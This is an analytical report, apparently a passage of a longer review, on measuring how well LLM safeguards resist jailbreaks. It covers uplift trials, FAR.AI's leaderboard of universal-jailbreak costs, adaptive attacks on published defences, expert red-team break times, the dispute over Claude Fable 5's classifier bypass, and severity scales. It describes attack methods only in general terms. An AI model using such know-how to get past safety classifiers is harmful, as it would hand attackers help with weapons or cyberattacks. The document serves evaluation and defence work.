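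Very strong safeguards can make the formula's result negative, which would mean that attackers are less likely to succeed with the guarded assistant than with no assistant. A real attacker would give up on the assistant and use a search engine, so a developer should treat a negative result as zero.

A red team that finds nothing poses a different problem, because there is no curve to extrapolate. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that people spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with both one every 580 hours and one every 10,000 hours, which would produce very different risk estimates.

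### What a laboratory trial found about uplift

Researchers can measure uplift directly, at least for harmless stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, and received no protocols or instructions on which materials to use.

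Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives evidence about the difference between p_none and p_pre, before most safeguards have any effect.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

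Other measures favoured the AI models more. Participants who had them did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though this difference also fell just short of significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were more likely to reach the step. In an analysis that pooled the tasks and was not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a tenfold benefit looks very unlikely for these participants and models.

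Trials of written work, including Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4, have found bigger effects. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper about protecting openly available models, cites a study in which people with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as people with internet access alone. The uplift model's input is the chance of completing the whole project. The laboratory result is a better guide to that chance, because getting the written answers right is only part of the work.

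The risk estimate depends heavily on which result a developer uses. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three core tasks together is a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, while the invented example assumed a ratio of ten. With a ratio of 1.32, the unguarded assistant would add about 3 deaths a year rather than 90. Even at the top of the range it would add 13.5, so the developer could release it with no safeguards.

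That would be a reckless conclusion to draw about a model released in late 2026. The models helped participants so little partly because they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. People also get better at using AI. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that part of the difficulty is handling equipment, and a better chatbot may not help much with that. The 2025 data don't show whether these improvements matter more than the hands-on difficulty.

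Hong and colleagues call for more testing in physical laboratories as models improve, but these trials are slow. Theirs ended in August 2025, and they published the results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Unless trials get faster, a developer will usually have to make decisions about a new model using uplift results from an older one.

### Whether a better score means a safer product

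A developer can improve a safeguard's test score without making its product much safer. In *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026), Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu argue that better engineering alone may not solve this problem, because safeguards often have to judge a request by its wording and by what users say about themselves, and attackers can copy both. If a nursing student and a poisoner type the same question about a drug's lethal dose, a safeguard that sees only the text must either answer both or refuse both.

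Wu and colleagues prove that when attackers can copy all the evidence about a user's purpose, a system that keeps giving useful answers cannot reduce the help attackers get in the worst case below some minimum. They describe this as a trilemma between useful capability, reliable safety and open access. If a classifier improved from blocking 90% of openly malicious requests to blocking 99%, an attacker who asks innocent-looking questions would notice no difference.

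This is a serious objection to using block rates as evidence of safety, but a weaker one to the method that Clymer and colleagues propose. Their red teamers may reword a request or split it into parts, and they succeed if they get the information by any means. If innocent-looking questions work, the red team's curves should show very short evasion times, and the estimated risk should rise. A minimum level of help is also different from a minimum level of harm, because some of that help may be available in any library. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' proposal also checks users' identities. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend trusted credentials, which add information that is hard to copy, although they find that removing the minimum entirely takes a stronger condition.

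The defence depends on which requests the experts write, though. If the requests all look dangerous, the red team won't measure how much an attacker can learn from harmless-looking ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest including tasks particularly close to legitimate uses, and a reviewer should check for those first.

### Use by developers

Clymer and colleagues demonstrate their method only on a hypothetical developer. A month earlier, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind had stated a similar aim of building safety cases to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". Anthropic's 2025 report has several parts in common with Clymer and colleagues' method, including a defined threat, red-team hours, an uplift trial and a forecast about jailbreaks after release. But Anthropic had no numerical threshold, so it couldn't finish the calculation.

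Uncertainty about attackers is a fair reason for a company not to publish an expected number of deaths. The company can still publish how long its red teamers took to get each answer, or what share of the added risk its safeguards remove under several stated assumptions about uplift.

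## FAR.AI's leaderboard and the limits of red-team coverage

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four companies' flagship models. The estimate was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

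*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that developers mostly compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell which company's safeguards are stronger. FAR.AI's leaderboard tested all four models against the same attacks. The results for Fable 5 and Sol are harder to interpret than the others, because a red team can also fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

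### 1,500 attacks on four models

Jailbreaks usually combine several techniques. FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks, called variants. More than 100 million variants are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. FAR.AI asked each of the four models to classify every request. In all but one of the 1,440 cases, the model either labelled the request harmful or refused to classify it, so the test largely avoids the problem of "harmful" prompts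 that break no policy.

Running every variant on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter:

1. It tried each variant on 8 requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to the next stage for that domain.
2. It tried those variants on 24 new requests in the domain, again requiring success on at least half.
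3. It ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

A variant needed to pass in only one of the five domains to enter a model's total.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
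| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, but both kinds mostly exploited the same weak spots. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-chosen variants had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a slow but fair way to find where a model is weak.

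Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Even without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything. The systems around Grok and Gemini blocked no explosives or cyberattack requests at that stage.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 figure is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

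A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten small variations on one idea are not ten separate discoveries. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate. It imagines an attacker who takes variants in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops those that work on fewer than half. The attacker tests the others on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. Roughly,

cost = price per query × variants tried before one succeeds × queries per variant

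with a correction for near-duplicates. Leaving out biology, this comes to between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the quick first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

For cyberattacks with Grok alone, FAR.AI's estimates range from $24 (the simple average) to $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried. I trust the ranking much more than the prices, which cover only what the companies charge for queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI also overstates one result in its announcement, claiming that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but its technical report shows no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

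When none of the variants succeeded, the second formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead assumed about three successes, the largest number compatible at the 95% level with having found none. This gives the lower bound of $14,200.

The bound is the same for Grok in biology as for Fable 5 in all five domains, but this is not evidence that their safeguards are equally strong, because the bound depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many variants without a success, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even with the same safeguards. The bound is also on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

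### What finding nothing proves

Suppose that a share p of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − p)^1000

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. More generally, if n random trials produce no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

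Because 0.3% of the 10^8 variants is 300,000, FAR.AI's random search is compatible with about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, all built from the 67 techniques in the study. The count is approximate because FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 main types of attack, which may not contain equal numbers of variants. To lower the bound to 1,000, FAR.AI would have to test 300,000 random variants and find no universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1.1 million at the price per variant it paid for Grok.

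The expert's 500 failures help lower the bound, although the rule of three doesn't strictly apply to variants that someone chose on purpose. On Grok, the expert's choices were 12 times as likely to work as random variants. If the same were true on Fable 5, and 0.3% of random variants worked, about 18 of the 500 should have succeeded, but none did. Assuming the same 12-fold advantage, the bound drops to around 50,000 variants. But that assumption may well be wrong for the best-defended models, since a careful developer would first have trained its classifiers to catch the techniques that usually work.

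Both calculations cover only attacks of the kind FAR.AI sampled. A jailbreak that relies on a technique outside FAR.AI's 67 could not have been sampled, so even a larger sample would provide no statistical bound on how many such jailbreaks exist. The sample also left out long tasks that a model carries out with tools, because FAR.AI tested only chat.

A model with no universal jailbreaks on record can still give harmful answers. FAR.AI would not have counted an attack as universal if it worked on only 70% of the requests in a domain. When FAR.AI asked each question ten times with no jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to 1 of the 36 technical requests about cyberattacks, and Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15 of the 180 technical requests across all domains.

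### Successes that the judge missed

The 23.6% miss rate of FAR.AI's automated judge comes from a set of 600 responses labelled by people, on which the judge also wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. Suppose that an attack truly works on 95% of requests and that the judge's errors are independent of one another. The attack's expected score is

0.95 × 0.764 + 0.05 × 0.023 = 0.727

which is below the 75% cut-off. With 72 requests, such an attack would pass the final stage a little under 40% of the time. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests.

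In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would average only 67% and have less than a one in ten chance of being counted as universal. Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than finding none for cyberattacks, where the judge missed 11%. It is still some evidence, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

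The judge's errors probably aren't independent. If it tends to miss successes on particular requests, every attack's measured success rate is capped at a similar level. If it tends to miss successes from particular techniques, perhaps because they produce answers in an unusual form, attacks that use those techniques could have measured success rates near zero even when they work.

*AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the judge's misses don't affect comparisons between models, because the miss rates were similar. But FAR.AI could calculate those rates only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. People also labelled 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels included no successful jailbreaks for the judge to miss, so its miss rate on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown.

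Those 200 responses are also reassuring because people read them directly. By the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of the responses in that part of the test were successful jailbreaks, so the judge can't have missed many there. A rare universal jailbreak could still be among the variants that nobody checked by hand. Having people read the responses to any variant that scores between 50% and 75% would be an inexpensive improvement.

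### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out what it calls dynamic attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the target and uses the results to improve the attack. It says these can be particularly effective against the most robust models but would cost too much to run across so many requests. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately easier than it could have been.

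In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose automated ones. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

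| Type of defence | Number retested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | More than 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | More than 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | One bypassed in every case; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

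Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that add instructions. For one of the trained models, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark, but adaptive attacks, which can respond to the defence, raised it to 96%. A low success rate for fixed attacks is evidently poor evidence of how well a defence resists adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every case had at least one participant who succeeded. The competition counted the best result from the whole crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the automated search.

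These results don't imply that Fable 5 would fail 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately and allowed attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, a filter's confidence scores. They write that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A defence that eventually fails can still take an attacker weeks to break. Anthropic and OpenAI also combine several protections, which may help, although adaptive attacks still succeeded when Nasr and colleagues combined filters.

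In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists this attack among the methods it excluded from its test. Outside experts had also used automated tools to break Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Fable 5 and Sol came out later and may be stronger, but FAR.AI's test can't show whether they would withstand attacks of this type.

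### Hours of expert work

Evaluators can account for attackers' adaptation by letting a skilled person attack the system freely and recording how long it takes to break. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, one leading system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

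In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of the institute puts the times at 10 minutes for the earlier system and 7 hours for the later one. Davies also says that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single robustness figure for a whole product can therefore be very misleading, just as Grok's results in biology are little guide to its results in explosives.

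Seven hours is a large improvement but still only a working day. The AI Security Institute says its measure of success doesn't account for whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

Expert time has an advantage over a count of zero because it gives a finite number that can rise or fall. But it depends on the expert, and someone who has broken an earlier version may work faster on the next one. A new automated attack can also replace hours of skilled work with computing time. The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of unnamed systems in a heavily defended domain, tested in 2024 and 2025, so applying it to current models or to the industry as a whole would be a mistake.

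According to Davies, scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't count on smarter models being safer from misuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that the difference in safeguards usually depends on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into strong defences.

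### Results for later models

FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them, and its July ranking is already a poor guide to the models people use in December. Other tests cover some of the newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because an attack can succeed once without working on 75% of the requests in a domain.

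The security company F5 ranks models with its own attacks. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (August 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, which matches FAR.AI's order. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since ranked a later model, Grok 4.7 High, third. If the improvement holds up in other tests, xAI fixed much of the problem within months.

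In November, FAR.AI published a separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under one simple attack. A developer that published only the first number would badly mislead readers about the model's safeguards, even though the number is accurate.

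### The case for a minimum standard

FAR.AI accepts that its test can't certify a model as secure, and instead proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, developers should have reasonable, up-to-date protections, so that no known or easily found attack of the kinds FAR.AI lists reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Checking for this minimum requires only public attack techniques and a comparison with defences that other companies already use, not a full safety case.

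I find this convincing as a way to identify bad safeguards. One confirmed universal jailbreak is enough to fail a model, without the rule of three or any assumption about attacks outside the sample. The judge's misses don't cast doubt on a failing result, since they only make a model look safer than it is. Its false alarms are too rare to raise an ineffective attack's score to 75%.

The standard also helps show whether companies lack methods or motivation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology", and the evidence mostly supports that for this minimum standard. Anthropic and OpenAI met it with protections whose general design is public. Google DeepMind and xAI could have run a similar random search on their own models for a few thousand dollars in query costs, plus the work of building the software. Both already screened biology requests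 heavily but screened other domains much less. xAI's framework no longer contains a numeric limit on harmful answers that such a test could have checked.

The claim is too strong if it means that any developer can catch up immediately. FAR.AI writes that the best safeguards took more than a year of testing and improvement. Heavy screening can also block legitimate work, which the leaderboard doesn't measure, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, and FAR.AI's standard would be better with a similar check.

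The pass mark also needs to be more precise, because "readily discoverable" has no number attached. Chance would affect the result near any cut-off. If 0.1% of variants were universal jailbreaks for a model, a tester who tried 1,000 random variants would find none about 37% of the time. A government that made the standard a condition of public contracts, as FAR.AI suggests, would have to specify how many variants to test and how to handle borderline cases.

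Once contracts depend on a test, developers will train for it. There are too many possible combinations for memorising individual attacks to be useful, but a company could still train its classifiers on the 67 techniques and neglect everything else. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating particular attacks as targets for this reason. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard regularly, which should help if developers don't learn the new techniques before the test.

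Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, and Anthropic has credited it with red-teaming earlier classifiers. A company that has already seen some of FAR.AI's attacks may have fixed those weaknesses, and would then do better on the leaderboard than against an unfamiliar attacker. This is less likely to explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 because F5's ranking agrees with FAR.AI's.

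An adaptive attack with a fixed budget would be the next useful measurement for models that already pass. FAR.AI could give the same attacker $10,000 and two weeks for each model, then publish how many harmful requests the attacker got answered and how long each took. FAR.AI has postponed adaptive attacks to a future version of the standard, mainly because of their cost. Using fewer requests would make them affordable and still give Anthropic and OpenAI a more informative result than zero.

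## The dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a single reported bypass. Anthropic and the government disagreed over whether one narrow bypass meant the safeguards had failed, and no accepted standard existed to settle the question. About seven weeks after the removal, FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for the model.

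### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead and the user sees a notice.

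In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got past the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

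On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

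According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and issued the directive. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

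### What each side counted as failure

Anthropic gave the most weight to the absence of a universal jailbreak after what it described as thousands of hours of testing. It regarded narrow jailbreaks as unavoidable and wrote that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government acted on a finding much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Since its directive included no explanation, most public information about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding looking minor.

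When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create Microsoft's bug bounty programmes, also judged the finding weak.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show what else the technique could get the model to do. Red teamers often demonstrate a jailbreak on an easy task, and the same jailbreak may work on a hard one. With safeguards off, Fable 5's underlying model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, compared with 8.8% for the earlier Opus 4.8. A bypass that gave access to that ability would be serious, even if it was first demonstrated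 on an easy task.

The way to find out is to try Amazon's technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't say how many harder tasks it tried. Giving that number would have addressed the government's apparent worry better than listing the weaker models did.

The government's own testers seem to have been less worried. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before the suspension, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, and those from after it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't cite any CAISI figures, so outsiders can't tell what this judgement is based on.

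### Figures and missing denominators

The system card for the two models contains more evidence about safeguards than most system cards do, but several of its main results lack a number that readers need to interpret them.

| Test | System attacked | Result | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts; no universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each | Number of participants |
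| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, none successful | Hours and number of participants |
| Automated red teaming | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 | Number of tasks |
| Test by an unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No compliance with single harmful requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks | Number of requests |

In its launch post, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's system card, most of those hours were spent attacking a different model. The classifier was the same, but the probe that does the first stage of screening had to be trained separately for each model. Anthropic lists this as a caveat and also notes that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

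The number of hours is itself an estimate. At 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, participants averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts must have been quick variations on the same idea. The "thousands of hours" in the June statement also include work by the government, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic didn't break down the total.

The automated red-teaming result is the most persuasive comparison in the table, since the same attacker faced every model. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and retry after a block. The precision of the 5% figure depends on the number of tasks. Two successes in 40 tasks would give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%, while 20 in 400 would give 3% to 8%. In either case, Fable 5 did far better than Opus 4.8.

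On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so this result shows how well they recognise undisguised hacking. Anthropic concluded from results like this that Fable 5 gives ordinary users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, which takes over after a block. That conclusion is reasonable for users who don't attempt a jailbreak.

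Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes allowed several steps of a longer attack, but the team couldn't reliably complete a whole one. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model, and it warned that these times did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models.

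Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got the Opus 4.8 stand-in to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. The company needed five days to adapt a method it had developed against earlier safeguards. Neither result contradicts Anthropic's expectation, but a criminal group can easily spare several days. Anthropic's case therefore depends on detecting and stopping attackers after a jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, but has not published how quickly its monitoring catches a successful jailbreak.

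### What "over 99%" refers to

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure the share of all jailbreaks that the safeguards stop. A high score was also to be expected, because Anthropic had trained the classifier specifically to block the behaviour that Amazon's researchers described. In its 2025 repair experiment, by contrast, Anthropic tested a retrained classifier on later attacks that were not part of the training.

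Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried or how often the old classifier had blocked the same technique. It says the responses that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need, in which case the remaining 1% matters little. But if some of them do contain that detail, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

Anthropic announced the fix 18 days after the directive, which provides a repair time, a measure its February risk report had left out. The 18 days are probably not typical, because Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry and also had to satisfy the government.

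### The cost of the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Letting through only requests that look clearly safe reduces the chance of letting through a harmful one. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it gave Fable 5 a much wider one than any earlier model had.

After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of four categories that its classifiers should distinguish:

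- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- *High-risk dual uses* include developing exploits and testing a company's defences by breaking in. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 should block it until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking.
- *Low-risk dual uses* include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
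- *Benign uses*, such as debugging and installing security updates, should go through. Any blocks are likely to be false positives.

The margin, which lies mostly in the low-risk category, affects what counts as a failure. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets past the classifiers but reaches only material inside the margin. On this view, the margin had worked as intended. The exploit demonstration is harder to class as minor because exploit development is on the high-risk list, although a harmless demonstration is also a normal part of reporting a flaw. Nobody outside the company could have checked the classification in June, because Anthropic had not yet published the list.

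A wider margin means more blocked work for legitimate users, and at launch there was no good public measure of how much. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the remaining share of under 5% includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all sessions, including those where people use Fable 5 for essays or spreadsheets. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 sessions involve security work, and 2,400 of those sessions switch to Opus 4.8, along with 1,600 of the other sessions. The overall switch rate would be 4%, but the rate for security work would be 80%.

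Judging the classifiers requires knowing what share of legitimate security requests they block. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't say by how much. The public got a figure only for the repair's benefit, which isn't enough to judge it by, because a classifier can block 99% of almost anything if it is allowed enough false alarms.

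Users can see when the switch happens. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that Anthropic originally planned to weaken some answers about developing frontier AI models without telling the user, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Hidden interventions would have made it much harder for outsiders to count false positives.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

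Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score |
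|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
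| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

As SecurityBrief UK explains, assessors add the four scores to get an initial rating. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can't lower the initial rating, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

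The floor is a sensible protection against a company playing down an embarrassing result, but it doesn't protect the scores that go into the sum, which involve plenty of judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers already contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's draft doesn't name an independent assessor to settle such disagreements.

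Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to discover the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreak counts as serious. In the third, someone gets a present-day model to do the same thing, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

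Measuring against a baseline is right in principle, for the same reason that a study of uplift needs a control group. Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0 under this rule, since weaker models could match it. That rating would be convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute, but any scale that properly accounts for uplift would give the same result.

Anthropic's baseline moves because it counts other AI models among the tools that attackers already have. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models receive lower severity ratings, even though attackers have more help than before. The lower ratings would correctly reflect that fixing any one jailbreak achieves little. But someone who tracked average ratings over time could conclude that the world was getting safer when it was getting more dangerous.

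Because the score accounts for discoverability, a jailbreak scores lower if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but if companies use the score to decide what to fix first, privately reported jailbreaks may wait longest for a fix, which would give researchers a reason to post them publicly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

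In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. Companies are more likely to rate jailbreaks in the same way now that an industry body backs a scale. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government a common vocabulary in June.

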